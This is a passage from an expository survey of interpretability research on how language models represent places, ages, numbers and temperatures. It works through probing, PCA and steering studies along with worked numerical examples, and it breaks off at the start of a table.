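Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, and the theory of separate country features doesn't predict it. If the features are at right angles and one country is missing from the training data, the ridge penalty gives that country's direction a weight of zero. The probe then puts all its places at the average location in the training data, near the middle of the map, which gives an error below 0.5. If the other predictions are accurate, always guessing the midpoint gives an average proximity error of 0.375 for places spread evenly along a line and about 0.29 for places spread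 evenly over a disc. Real places cluster in Europe and North America, so neither number applies exactly, but they suggest that the error of 0.164 for countries is better than a guess in the middle, while the 0.433 for boroughs may not be. The New York probe could be doing little more than recognising boroughs.

The predicted locations of the withheld places are better evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark plotted them and found that the probe mostly put withheld countries and states in the right direction relative to the rest of the map, but in the wrong absolute position. They take this as weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. If the model had only separate country features, the probe would put every withheld country at the same central spot.

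A made-up example shows how a probe can get a place's direction right but its position wrong. Suppose the average longitude in the data is 0 and a place in Thailand lies at 100 degrees east. The activation contains one coordinate that rises steadily with longitude all over the world, and a yes-or-no feature for Thailand. The probe could read the longitude from the shared coordinate alone, but spreading the weight over both gives a smaller ridge penalty. Say it gets 60 degrees from the shared coordinate and 40 from the Thailand feature. If we leave Thailand out of the training data, the probe never learns to add the 40 degrees, so it puts the place at 60 degrees east, which is on the correct side of the map but too close to the middle.

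The same numbers can also arise from a hierarchy of regional features, without any shared coordinate. Suppose the model has a feature for Asia, which the probe learns is worth 60 degrees, and a feature for Thailand worth another 40. Withholding Thailand again leaves the prediction at 60 degrees, because the probe still learns the value of the Asia feature from other Asian countries. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that the test does not exclude this possibility, just as withholding centuries did not exclude it for dates.

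Testing the probe on places within a withheld country would help distinguish the two theories. If the model uses a shared coordinate, the probe should put Chiang Mai north of Bangkok without having seen any place in Thailand. If the model has only features for Asia and Thailand, the probe should put both cities at the same point. But with enough smaller, overlapping regional features, the two theories would differ only slightly. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture something in between, that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones. They expect larger models to have more reference points and finer scales, down to neighbourhoods within cities.

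### Cities, lakes and a few components

The model might also have unrelated directions for the latitude of cities and the latitude of lakes. A probe fitted to both could add the two directions and make them look like a single map. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore withheld one type of place at a time, except the type that makes up most of the dataset, such as cities and towns in the world data. In the 70B model, the proximity error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for the world, from 0.173 to 0.203 for the United States and from 0.266 to 0.322 for New York.

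These increases are much smaller than those for withheld countries, so most of what the probe learns about the location of one type of place applies to the others. This is evidence against separate maps for cities and lakes. It doesn't address the objection about countries, because the probe could use the same Thailand feature to locate both Thai cities and Thai lakes.

The probes on a few principal components, described earlier, don't resolve that objection either. They recovered the rough order of places, but a few large regional features would also appear in the leading components and give much the same order. The probes needed more than two or three components because the first several separate types of place rather than locations.

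Two other lines of evidence, single neurons that respond to location and experiments that change them, concern whether the model uses the information.

### An atlas or a globe

Latitude and longitude are a human convention, and longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific, although the globe is continuous there. Fiji, at about 178 degrees east, and Samoa, at about 172 degrees west, are neighbours, but their longitudes differ by 350 degrees. If neighbouring places have similar activations, a linear probe must give them similar readings, so it can't get both longitudes right.

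jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, fitted probes to three-dimensional positions instead. For a place at latitude φ and longitude θ, on a globe of radius 1, these are

x = cos φ cos θ, y = cos φ sin θ, z = sin φ

The activations came from 70% of the way through Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the place names came from Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset. Before fitting, jacob_drori removed about 7,000 places whose country the model got wrong when asked. On a held-out fifth of the rest, the average straight-line distance through the Earth between true and predicted positions was 535 miles, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin.

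A linear probe can read both latitude and longitude and three-dimensional globe coordinates from the same kind of activation. To read all of these well, the probe needs activations that vary with location in more than two dimensions. If the model stored latitude and longitude along two straight directions and nothing else about place, a linear probe could not read x, because x is the product of their cosines. A surface that curves through many dimensions would provide the extra variation, just as the bent temperature curve let a linear probe read several functions of temperature.

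Country features would also be enough to produce the globe probe's result, because a probe that assigns each country its own value can place countries on a globe as easily as on a flat map. This objection is stronger for the globe probe than for the original map, because jacob_drori kept only places whose country the model knew and did not hold out whole countries. The average error of 535 miles doesn't rule out this explanation, since every place in mainland France is within that distance of the country's centre.

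One commenter on the post suggests that very simple models might give a similar globe, since the names of nearby places are statistically associated in text. If so, the globe would still be a real pattern in the activations, but finding one would be poor evidence that a language model understands the world in a way that a model based on simple word counts does not.

### A tree of countries

Bhalla and colleagues used coordinates as input. They filled in the template "The geographical coordinates {lat, lon} are in the country of" about 4,000 times, ran the prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, and took the layer 19 activation at the last token, "of". Their list of shapes describes geography as a "hierarchical tree" rather than a sheet or a sphere.

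A map-like representation would place towns near a border differently from a tree-like one. Strasbourg is in France, just across the Rhine from the German town of Kehl, and Brest is at the other end of France. Strasbourg is closer to Kehl than to Brest on a map, but in a tree that divides the world into countries and then regions, it shares a country branch with Brest and not with Kehl.

The tree doesn't contradict Gurnee and Tegmark's result, because the two experiments used different models and layers, and one read activations at the end of a place name while the other read them at the end of a sentence about numbers. The wording of that sentence may matter most. After "are in the country of", the model has to produce a country's name next. Activations at that point should contain a lot of information about the coming answer, so coordinates with the same answer should end up close together,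 however the model represents location elsewhere. A fair comparison would use the same places in a sentence that doesn't lead up to a country name. Bhalla and colleagues also didn't test geography by steering, so there is less evidence that the tree affects the model's output than there is for the temperature and age shapes.

### How word counts could produce either shape

A tree may need no special explanation. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive one from the assumption that words occur together more often the closer they are in a hierarchy. They work with a standard measure of how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

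Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j together, and Pᵢ is the probability of word i. The measure is 0 for unrelated words. Earlier work had shown that word2vec, a simple method for turning words into vectors, in effect finds the main eigenvectors of this table, the patterns that account for most of it. Each eigenvector gives one coordinate of the word vectors, and its eigenvalue determines how far the words spread out along that coordinate.

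Four countries are enough to see how a tree comes out. Let M be 1 for a country with itself, 0.5 for two countries on the same continent and 0.1 for two on different continents:

| | France | Spain | Japan | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Spain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Japan | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Korea | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The largest eigenvalue, 1.7, belongs to the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), which has the same value for all four countries and so doesn't distinguish them. The next, 1.3, belongs to (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates Europe from Asia. The last two, both 0.5, belong to (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates France from Spain, and (0, 0, 1, −1), which separates Japan from Korea. PCA would therefore separate the continents first, then the countries within them.

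Nava and Wyart prove that this order, from coarse to fine, holds for any regular binary tree as long as the measure is positive and falls with distance in the tree. They tested this on WordNet, a database that sorts English words into categories and subcategories, such as animal, bird and owl. The measure fell by about 71% with each further step in the curve they fitted. They then sampled trees of 15 words and compared the leading eigenvectors with the predicted ones. The match was much closer than for shuffled words, both in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model from Google. A model uses its output vectors to score possible next words, so they are not the same as activations in the middle of the network.

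None of these trees was geographical. The argument applies to countries only if place names occur together more often when they share a country or continent, which is plausible but which Nava and Wyart did not measure. They also cite earlier work with a similar method, in which how often cities occur together depends on their latitude and longitude, and the result is a smooth map. The same process can therefore give a map or a tree, depending on whether writers mention places together because they are near each other or because they belong to the same country. Writers presumably do both, which would give clusters for countries arranged roughly as on a map. This would also fit the results for the withheld countries, which were placed in the right direction but at the wrong position.

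### Places that the model has not seen

Gurnee and Tegmark withheld countries from the probe, but Llama 2 had presumably already read a great deal about them. Their test therefore measures whether the model's representation of a country such as Thailand lines up with those of other countries, not whether the model can work out what an unfamiliar place is like from its position. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied that ability in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, training models on some parts of a city and testing them on others.

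The data came from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. A language model extracted phrases about location, such as "Three blocks from the nearest beach", and each phrase was paired with the coordinates of its listing, giving 226,250 pairs for Los Angeles and 220,183 for London. A grid divided each city into cells, about 550 metres across in Los Angeles and 1.2 kilometres across in London, and a random fifth of the cells was set aside for testing. Three models, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, learned to write descriptions when given a location.

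The study compares several ways of giving the model a location. One is the number of the grid cell, which doesn't indicate which cells are neighbours. Another is the coordinates as text. A third is a continuous code of 144 numbers, which a trained adapter converts into a vector and inserts among the token vectors. Nearby locations have similar codes, even when their coordinates as text share few tokens. The scores in the table measure how similar in meaning Qwen3.5's descriptions for Los Angeles are to the real ones.

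| Form of the location | Locations in the training data | Withheld cells |
|---|---|---|
| Grid cell number | 0.559 | 0.493 |
| Coordinates as text | 0.562 | 0.535 |
| Continuous code | 0.554 | 0.543 |

Copying the descriptions of the four nearest training locations scored 0.521 on the withheld cells. The model with grid numbers did worse, although it remembered the training locations about as well as the other models. So a model can recall many facts about places without having anything that amounts to a map, which is the possibility the country objection raises.

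Text was slightly better than the continuous code for remembering and slightly worse for generalising. Chu and colleagues consider this reversal their central finding, but text was not always better for remembering. GPT-OSS scored higher on remembering London with the continuous code (0.573) than with text (0.566). On withheld cells, the code outperformed text for all three models in both cities, by 0.002 to 0.020, and its advantage tended to grow with distance from the nearest training location. To test whether the new descriptions contained useful information, Chu and colleagues added them to the training data of a separate system that finds locations from descriptions. In London, this raised the share of correct hits from 55.1% to at most 56.0%, compared with 55.5% when the added descriptions were copied from the nearest neighbours.

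Before this training, the models could hardly describe the two cities from coordinates. In Los Angeles, all three scored below descriptions drawn at random from the training data. This is consistent with the poor results for New York. It is also compatible with the good world maps, which used place names rather than coordinates as input and covered a much coarser scale than a few hundred metres.

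Chu and colleagues also gave the models a description, asked for its coordinates and trained a small neural network as a probe to predict them from the activations. The probe's errors were lower after the models' training on the listings. Models trained with the continuous code did at least as well as those trained with text, even though they had never seen coordinates written out. The probes are nonlinear, so they don't show that the location is linearly decodable. Their test examples also came from the same parts of the city as their training examples.

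In a second analysis, Chu and colleagues sorted the activations for a grid of locations into ten clusters without using the coordinates. The clusters formed connected areas of the city with the continuous code but were fragmented with grid numbers. They take this as a sign that the model has organised its knowledge spatially. Some of the order may come from the input, because neighbouring locations already have similar continuous codes.

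### Objects in a described scene

A model can recall where Lyon is, but it has to get the position of a cup on an imaginary table from the prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied the second case with short texts that place objects relative to one another, such as "The cup is above the table." They combined 61 objects with six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind) and read the activations of Llama 3.2 3B at the last token before the full stop.

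Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but the relation is a word in the text, so a probe can succeed by detecting that the sentence contains "above". A more interesting result is how the relations fit together. If the model had something like a space with three axes, the direction for "below" should be opposite to the direction for "above", and the direction for "diagonally above and to the right" should be the sum of the directions for "above" and "right".

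Tehenan and colleagues found this pattern after projecting the activations onto a few principal components. After projection, the sums matched the directions for the diagonal relations with an average cosine of 0.99, but in the full activation space the average was only 0.40, an angle of about 67 degrees. Opposites showed a similar gap. At layer 24, the agreement between "in front" and the reverse of "behind" was 0.995 after projection and 0.11 before it. So the relations may form a three-dimensional arrangement within a small part of the activation, but the rest of the activation differs between them in ways this arrangement doesn't explain. Adding the directions to activations changed the model's answers as intended in 74% of trials, but in only 5% for "behind".

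"Above" is also a label rather than a distance. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) set problems in which the model has to compute a position that the prompt does not state. In one type, the text gives a chain of relations between objects, and the probe predicts the position of the last object relative to the first. In another, a point starts at the origin and goes through a series of moves, reflections, rotations and scalings, and the probe predicts its final coordinates. In the third, the model has to work out which way someone is facing after a series of turns.

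The scores were far below those for place names. For English problems, the best layer of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct gave an R² of 0.37 for the chains and 0.40 for the final coordinates, and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave 0.38 and 0.39. For the direction someone was facing, R² was close to zero in both models. Qwen's accuracy fell in the same order, from 62% on the coordinate problems to 49% on the chains and a near-chance 28% on the turns.

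Models may represent remembered positions much better than computed ones, but the gap in the results could also reflect how the probes were trained and scored. The probes for computed positions had only 2,000 training problems of each type, fewer than the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama activation, while the world map was based on tens of thousands of places. Wrong answers also complicate the comparison. When Qwen miscalculates a position, its activations may represent the wrong result accurately, but scoring the probe against the right one would treat that as a failure. An and colleagues report that many errors on coordinate problems were purely arithmetical.

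## Age: stated ages and the numbers they are written in

The sentence "They are 70 years old." states the age, whereas the location of Lyon has to come from what the model learned in training. A stated age is therefore easy to decode from the activations, but it is hard to tell whether they represent an age or only the number 70.

### One curve from 99 sentences

Bhalla and colleagues studied age and eight other concepts in the same way. They ran a set of texts about each concept through Llama 3.1 8B, saved the last token's activation at layer 19 and applied PCA. For six of the concepts, they wrote the texts by filling in a template.

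| Concept | Template | Examples | Their label for the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | "They are {age} years old." | 99 | line |
| Temperature | "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | line |
| Year | "The date is {year}" | 199 | helix |
| Day of the week | "It's {time} on {day}" | 420 | circle |
| Colour | "The hex code {code} is for the color" | about 900 | paraboloid |
| Place | coordinates, then "are in the country of" | about 4,000 | hierarchical tree |

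The texts for the other three concepts (sentence length, formality and political bias) were either existing or machine-written. A template keeps the rest of the sentence constant, which makes the plots easy to read. But each templated concept has only one template, so any of these shapes could depend on the template's wording.

In the plot for age, the points form an open curve along which similar ages lie close together. PCA isn't given the ages, so it can't produce this order by memorising labels, as a probe with 4,096 weights could. But the 99 sentences differ only in the number, so any pattern PCA finds in their activations must be related to it. The result is still informative because neighbouring numbers have activations that are close together, when they could have been scattered.

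The last token is the full stop, two words after the number, so attention must have moved the value there by layer 19, either directly from "70" or through "years" and "old". The model may have turned the number into something like an age in the process. Or attention may have only copied the model's representation of 70, in which case the curve orders numbers rather than ages and would look much the same for prices.

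This kind of copying occurs in arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, traced how GPT-J, an older model with 28 layers, adds two numbers. A small set of attention heads, the units that make up each attention part, carries the codes of both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Restoring the outputs of 20 of the 448 heads recovered 84% of the effect of restoring all of them. Judging whether the age curve could be a copy requires knowing what such number codes look like.

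### Circles for digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers and found that most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100. If the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 823 or 633 than 834. A model that stored the total as a noisy position on a number line would tend to miss by small amounts instead.

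They therefore looked for a separate code for each digit. Their probe has two weighted sums, fitted to the coordinates of the digit t on a circle:

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The angle of the resulting point gives the digit. Each coordinate is linearly decodable, but the digit itself isn't, because 9 and 0 are neighbours on the circle. Levy and Geva fitted these probes to 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes that used a single circle for the whole number were right less than 1% of the time, and those for most other number bases usually scored no more than 20%.

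Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a related code to GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the age study. They describe the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with the cosine and sine repeated for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one period, this would be an ordinary helix, which goes round a circle while it moves steadily along a line.

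The parts work together to represent a number such as 34. On the circle of period 10, 34 is 3.4 turns from zero, so its position is 0.4 of a turn, or 144 degrees. On the circle of period 100, its position is 0.34 of a turn, or 122.4 degrees.

| Number | Circle of period 10 | Coordinates | Circle of period 100 | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 122.4° | (−0.54, 0.84) |
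| 35 | 180° | (−1, 0) | 126° | (−0.59, 0.81) |
| 44 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 158.4° | (−0.93, 0.37) |

The small circle gives the last digit, so 34 and 44 share a point on it. The large circle separates them clearly but puts 34 and 35 at almost the same point. Levy and Geva's code has the same circle for the last digit, but the position on its tens circle changes only when the tens digit changes. Both 34 and 39 are at 108 degrees, and 40 is at 144 degrees.

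Circles are convenient for addition because angles can be added. On the small circle, 28 is at 288 degrees and 34 is at 144 degrees. These sum to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of the digit 2, and 28 + 34 is 62. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models add in this way. During addition, replacing activations with the fitted helix restored the right answer better than using an equal number of principal components. The principal components did better in three of five other numerical tasks, so the helix probably leaves out part of how the models represent numbers.

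The four circles alone couldn't produce the open age curve, which also needs the remaining term, the one that grows with a. The large circle places 99 only 7.2 degrees from 1, which would make a ring. A linear probe for the numbers 1 to 99 using only the four circles could reach an R² of at most about 0.63.

### Magnitude, and how it is spaced

Researchers disagree about the spacing of that term. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that after GPT-J's first layer, the leading principal component rises almost in proportion to the number from 0 to 99, then breaks sharply at 100. Zhu, Dai and Sui also concluded from linear probes that models encode values linearly (*Language Models Know the Value of Numbers*, 2024). Levy and Geva note that those probes' predictions correlated well with the true numbers but rarely matched them exactly.

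Other work, from 2025, found a logarithmic scale, on which equal ratios cover equal distances. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tried to settle the matter. The study took activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, averaged them over five sentences and measured the distance between every pair. It then compared two predictions:

- linear: distance = c + k·|n₁ − n₂|
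- logarithmic: distance = c + k·|log n₁ − log n₂|

In the second half of Llama 3 8B Instruct and of Mistral 7B Instruct, the logarithmic formula fit best at every layer. At Llama's best layers it accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for the linear one. Cacioli thinks the earlier findings are compatible with this result, because a smoothly compressed scale is still regular enough for a linear probe to read.

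If a model stored the numbers from 1 to 99 only on a single straight line with logarithmic spacing, the best linear probe would reach an R² of about 0.80. A higher score would require further coordinates, such as those of the circles or of a bend in the line.

Cacioli's results also aren't evidence against the digit circles. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards in the test, 16 end in zero, so the last digit hardly varied. The study did check for an effect of the number of digits, which explained 8% to 15% of the variation, compared with 55% to 63% for logarithmic size. But the number of digits is a different property from the value of each digit. A space of 4,096 dimensions can easily represent both magnitude and digits.

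Kumar and colleagues have since compared the shapes directly in their arithmetic study, fitting six named shapes, including a straight line, a circle and a simple helix, to the activations at the equals sign. In all 338 cases where one shape clearly fit best, it was either a torus, which combines two circles, or what they call a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the value. Ribbons were mostly the best fit for quantities that span the two-digit range, as ages do. The straight line was not the best fit in any of the 1,457 cases. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the three models, but digits matter a great deal at the equals sign in a sum and may not matter as much at the full stop after someone's age.

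If the age curve were a copy of a number code, it could therefore be open and bent, and perhaps crowded towards the high end, since on a logarithmic scale the step from 10 to 20 is 4.5 times as long as the step from 60 to 70. But crowding wouldn't prove that the curve represents numbers. Ten years make much more difference to a child than to a pensioner, so a model that represented ages by what they mean might also compress the later ones.

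*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that could describe the curve more carefully. The researcher specifies how far apart the values should be under each hypothesis, such as an evenly spaced line, a logarithmic line or a circle. The method finds the linear projection of the activations that best matches these distances, then measures the mismatch on held-out examples. Tiblias and colleagues applied this to dates, times of day and durations, and found that the shape changed with the question that followed the same text. This suggests that the curve for ages could also differ depending on whether the text is followed by a full stop or by a question about who is older.

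### A test that would separate numbers from ages

The template itself can't show whether the model represents an age. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to express this. The floor is the best score that a predictor could achieve from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score from the whole input. A probe's result is then

(probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

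so it counts only to the extent that it exceeds what the simple part already gives away. In "They are 70 years old.", the simple part is the number, which determines the age exactly. Floor and ceiling are both 1, and there is no gap for a probe to fill.

A better test would separate age from number. One could fit a probe to the stated ages and apply it, unchanged, to the full stop in sentences with numbers that aren't ages, such as "It costs 70 dollars." and "It is 70 miles away.", and in sentences that imply an age without a number, such as "She is a toddler." and "She is a pensioner." Spearman correlation is the right measure because new wording may shift all the activations by the same amount, which would ruin R² but preserve the order of the probe's predictions.

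| Prices and distances | Ages in words | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| in order | out of order | the probe reads the number |
| out of order | in order | the probe reads the age |
| in order | in order | the probe reads a general scale from small to large, or a mixture |
| out of order | out of order | the probe depends on the wording of the template |

Levy and Geva fitted digit probes only to numerals, then applied them to the words from "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B. At the best layer, the probes were right 68.6% of the time. An age probe that gets "seventy years old" right may therefore still be detecting the number rather than the age.

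No published study appears to have run this test on ages, but a few have tried parts of it on other quantities. One part would be to change the unit, since 24 months is the same age as 2 years, while 24 years is a very different age. Cacioli did this for durations and distances, comparing activations at the last token of each expression. Expressions for the same amount in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", had less similar activations than different amounts in the same unit. This suggests that the models had no common scale of duration at that token. However, the last token would normally be the unit, so two phrases ending in "minutes" start from the same vector there, and this alone makes their activations more alike.

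Applying a number probe to a new context has also given mixed results. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used linear probes on Mistral 7B to predict the logarithm of a number. R² was above 0.998 in artificial prompts but only 0.51 in text from scientific papers. The study attributes the near-perfect scores to the probes overfitting one very specific format. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) takes its numbers from about 700,000 passages of ordinary text because a probe meant for monitoring models has to work on such text.

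These results make the second row of the table less conclusive than it looks. A probe could fail on prices even if the model used the same kind of number code for prices and ages, because the code might lie in different directions. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found an example of this in *The Representational Geometry of Number*. They put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about quantities, comparisons, sums and sequences, and read the activations at the number. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of variation for one task usually accounted for less than 20% of the variation in another. But the numbers were arranged in much the same way across tasks, and linear maps could largely turn one task's activations into another's. Such maps are fairly easy to find with only nine numbers, but *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026), a study of temperature, similarly reports matching arrangements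 in nearly perpendicular directions.

If the existing probe fails on prices, a study of age should therefore also look for a rotation that maps the age curve onto the price curve, and test it on numbers not used to find it. Success would suggest that the model stores a number code separately for each context. The study would still need the examples of toddlers and pensioners, because only they can show that the curve has anything to do with age.

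Bhalla and colleagues also steered the model by moving activations along the curve, and tracked the probabilities of words such as "young" and "elderly". A change in these probabilities wouldn't show that layer 19 already represents an age, because a later layer could compute "elderly" from a plain copy of the number 70.

### A birth year recalled from a name

A quantity can't be confused with a number in the prompt if the prompt doesn't contain one. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?" and read the activation at the last token of the name, 30% of the way through the model. They used 1,000 well-known people from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and did the same for five other properties, including death years, populations and latitudes.

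Their probe was meant to predict the year the model would give, whether or not that year was correct. Wrong answers therefore don't complicate its scores, as they did for computed positions, but the results describe the model's answers rather than its knowledge.

They used partial least squares instead of ridge regression. Unlike PCA, this method chooses directions along which the activations vary together with the target. If A is the table of centred activations and y the list of centred years, the first direction is proportional to Aᵀy. The method then removes what this direction explains and finds the next one.

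With seven such directions, R² for birth years was 0.91. R² was at least 0.79 for every other property except the elevation of places, where it was 0.43. When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the labels or replaced the activations with random vectors, the method found nothing that predicted the target, so memorisation doesn't explain the scores. They also point out that probes on principal components, as in Gurnee and Tegmark's study, needed 50 to 100 components, while their own method needed 2 to 17.

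These numbers are weak evidence about the shape of the representation. Partial least squares combines its seven directions into one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so the result is a linear probe, and a good score means that the birth year is linearly decodable. We would also expect partial least squares to need fewer directions than PCA, because it uses the labels to choose them.

Birth years also differ from stated ages in that they are lower for older people and don't change as a person gets older. A birth year is still a number, though, even if the model has yet to write it. The model has already read "In what year was" when it reaches the name, so the activation there may contain part of the answer. The same study's steering results raise this possibility again, because changes along the birth-year directions also changed the model's answers about unrelated properties.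 In the smaller Llama 2 7B, this happened almost as consistently as the intended effect. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that different properties may share a general scale from small to large, which the model converts into years or inhabitants depending on context. This would correspond to the third row of the table above.

### The age group of a user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied how a chatbot represents a user's age when no number is involved. They wanted to show users what the chatbot had inferred about them, including their age. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat write 4,000 conversations in which the user was a child (under 13), an adolescent (13 to 17), an adult (18 to 64) or an older adult. They then added "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation, ran it through Llama 2 Chat 13B and read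 the activation at the last token.

For each age group, they fitted a separate linear probe that gives the probability that the user belongs to it. Probes on the best layer reached 98% accuracy on 800 held-out conversations. Probes that read the end of the user's last message, without the added words, reached 96%, so the added words help only a little and the model gathers information about the user's age without being prompted.

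This design can't show whether ages lie along a curve, because four yes-or-no probes would work equally well if the groups lay in order along a line, at the corners of a solid or anywhere else that a flat boundary can separate them. A person of 20 and a person of 60 have the same label, so the probes aren't trained to distinguish them. "Older adult" may also stand for topics and phrasing more than for a number of years.

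Chen and colleagues observe that accuracy generally rises with depth, and take this as a sign that the probes don't just pick up the raw text. This argument is weak because the last token has received little information from the conversation at the first layers, and attention needs several layers to bring more. Accuracy would rise with depth even if the last token only received information about which words were used.

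Another of their results suggests that the probes rely on wording. To check the data, they asked GPT-4 to guess the age group from each conversation, and it matched the intended label 88% of the time. The probes matched it 98% of the time. The comparison favours the probes, because GPT-4 wasn't trained on these labels, and many of its disagreements were between neighbouring groups. Still, the ten-point gap may mean that the probes learned how the two models write when asked to imitate a child.

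A floor computed from the text of the conversations would show how well the wording alone predicts the user's age. Garg used such floors to re-examine four well-known claims from probing studies, including the claim that models represent their users' demographics. Some held up, while the text itself largely explained others. If the wording alone predicted the right age group 95% of the time, for example, a probe with 98% accuracy would improve on it by three points out of a possible five. It would be hard to show with such conversations that the model forms an idea of the user's age.

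Age is harder to detect in conversations with real people. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) fitted linear probes for age group and other traits to Gemma and Llama models, using two datasets of conversations with users whose traits were known. The probes generally did better than random guessing and than always naming the largest group, but only in some of the later layers. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a compact summary of what a model has inferred about its user, which researchers can read and alter. Neither study treats age as a quantity. That would require conversations with users whose age in years is known, and a probe that could place a 43-year-old between people aged 42 and 44 without having been trained on anyone aged 43.

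## Temperature: degrees and words for hot and cold

Bhalla and colleagues studied temperature the same way as age, using their 150 sentences about Fahrenheit temperatures and layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. In the PCA plot, the points form an open curve, with similar temperatures close together along it.

As with age, the curve may reflect only the order of the numbers. All the sentences use one template and one scale, so the curve also doesn't show where 20 °C or "a freezing day" would fall.

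Another result from the same study depends less on the template. Bhalla and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 500 million tokens of general text. These networks rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. They then grouped features that tend to be active together, and one group corresponded to the temperature curve. But features that respond to the numbers in weather reports might also form such a group.

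100 °C, 212 °F and "boiling water" all describe the same temperature, so they help separate the quantity from the number. If a model represents temperature itself, its activations for all three should have something in common.

### A direction from cold to hot

The simplest way a model could represent temperature is as a single direction from cold to hot, whatever the wording. Researchers tested this idea on word vectors before large language models. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, built scales for 17 properties, including temperature, from pairs of opposite words. For size, they subtracted each of the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge", and averaged the nine differences. Any other word's position on the scale is the length of its vector along this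 average direction.

Across 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size, the median correlation between the positions and people's ratings was 0.47. Individual correlations ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost.

The nine differences behind a scale were far from parallel. An earlier version of the study, *Semantic projection* (2018), reports a mean cosine of 0.533 between one difference and the average of the other eight, compared with 0.095 for differences that belong to two separate properties. So "large minus small" and "huge minus tiny" share a direction, but each also has a large component that the other lacks.

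### Vectors for degrees and for kinds of water

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues looked for a link between numerical temperatures and words for water. They mainly used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They built one vector for each degree from −20 to 110 °C, one for each degree from −10 to 240 °F, and one for each of 18 expressions such as "snow", "fog" and "boiling water".

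Each is a difference-of-means vector. To make one, you collect texts that express a concept and similar texts that don't, and subtract the average activations:

v = (average with the concept) − (average without it)

Whatever the two sets of texts have in common cancels out. Cowley and colleagues then scaled each vector to length 1. For the numerical temperatures, the texts were answers to 72 questions about an instrument's reading. One set of answers contained a reading, as in "The thermometer reads about 20°C", and the other contained statements that no clear reading was available. The Fahrenheit texts differed from the Celsius ones only in the number and the unit. For water, a language model wrote short scenes with and without the substance. These scenes contained no numerical temperatures, and the thermometer texts contained no water words.

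The vector for "boiling water" presumably still reflects kitchens and kettles as well as heat. Cowley and colleagues therefore worked with differences between two vectors of the same kind, which they call moves. The move from icy to boiling water is

v(boiling water) − v(icy water)

and its counterpart is the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. The subtraction removes whatever the two vectors share, such as the fact that both are about water.

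They then asked whether the moves relate to one another in the same way in both domains. If they do, and the move from icy to boiling water is more like the one from cold to hot water than the one from cool to warm water, then the move from 1 to 100 °C should also be more like the one from 8 to 55 °C than the one from 15 to 35 °C. They computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between every two moves within each domain, then measured the agreement between the two lists of distances with the Spearman correlation. This method never compares a water vector directly with a temperature vector.

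This kind of agreement is called a second-order isomorphism, a term Shepard and Chipman introduced in 1970 for mental representations. They argued that the mental representation of a square should be more similar to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash, though it doesn't have to be square itself.

### An example with four temperatures

In a made-up model with four coordinates, two domains can have exactly the same arrangement but share no direction. This example leaves out the scaling to length 1.

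| Temperature | Vector | Words | Vector |
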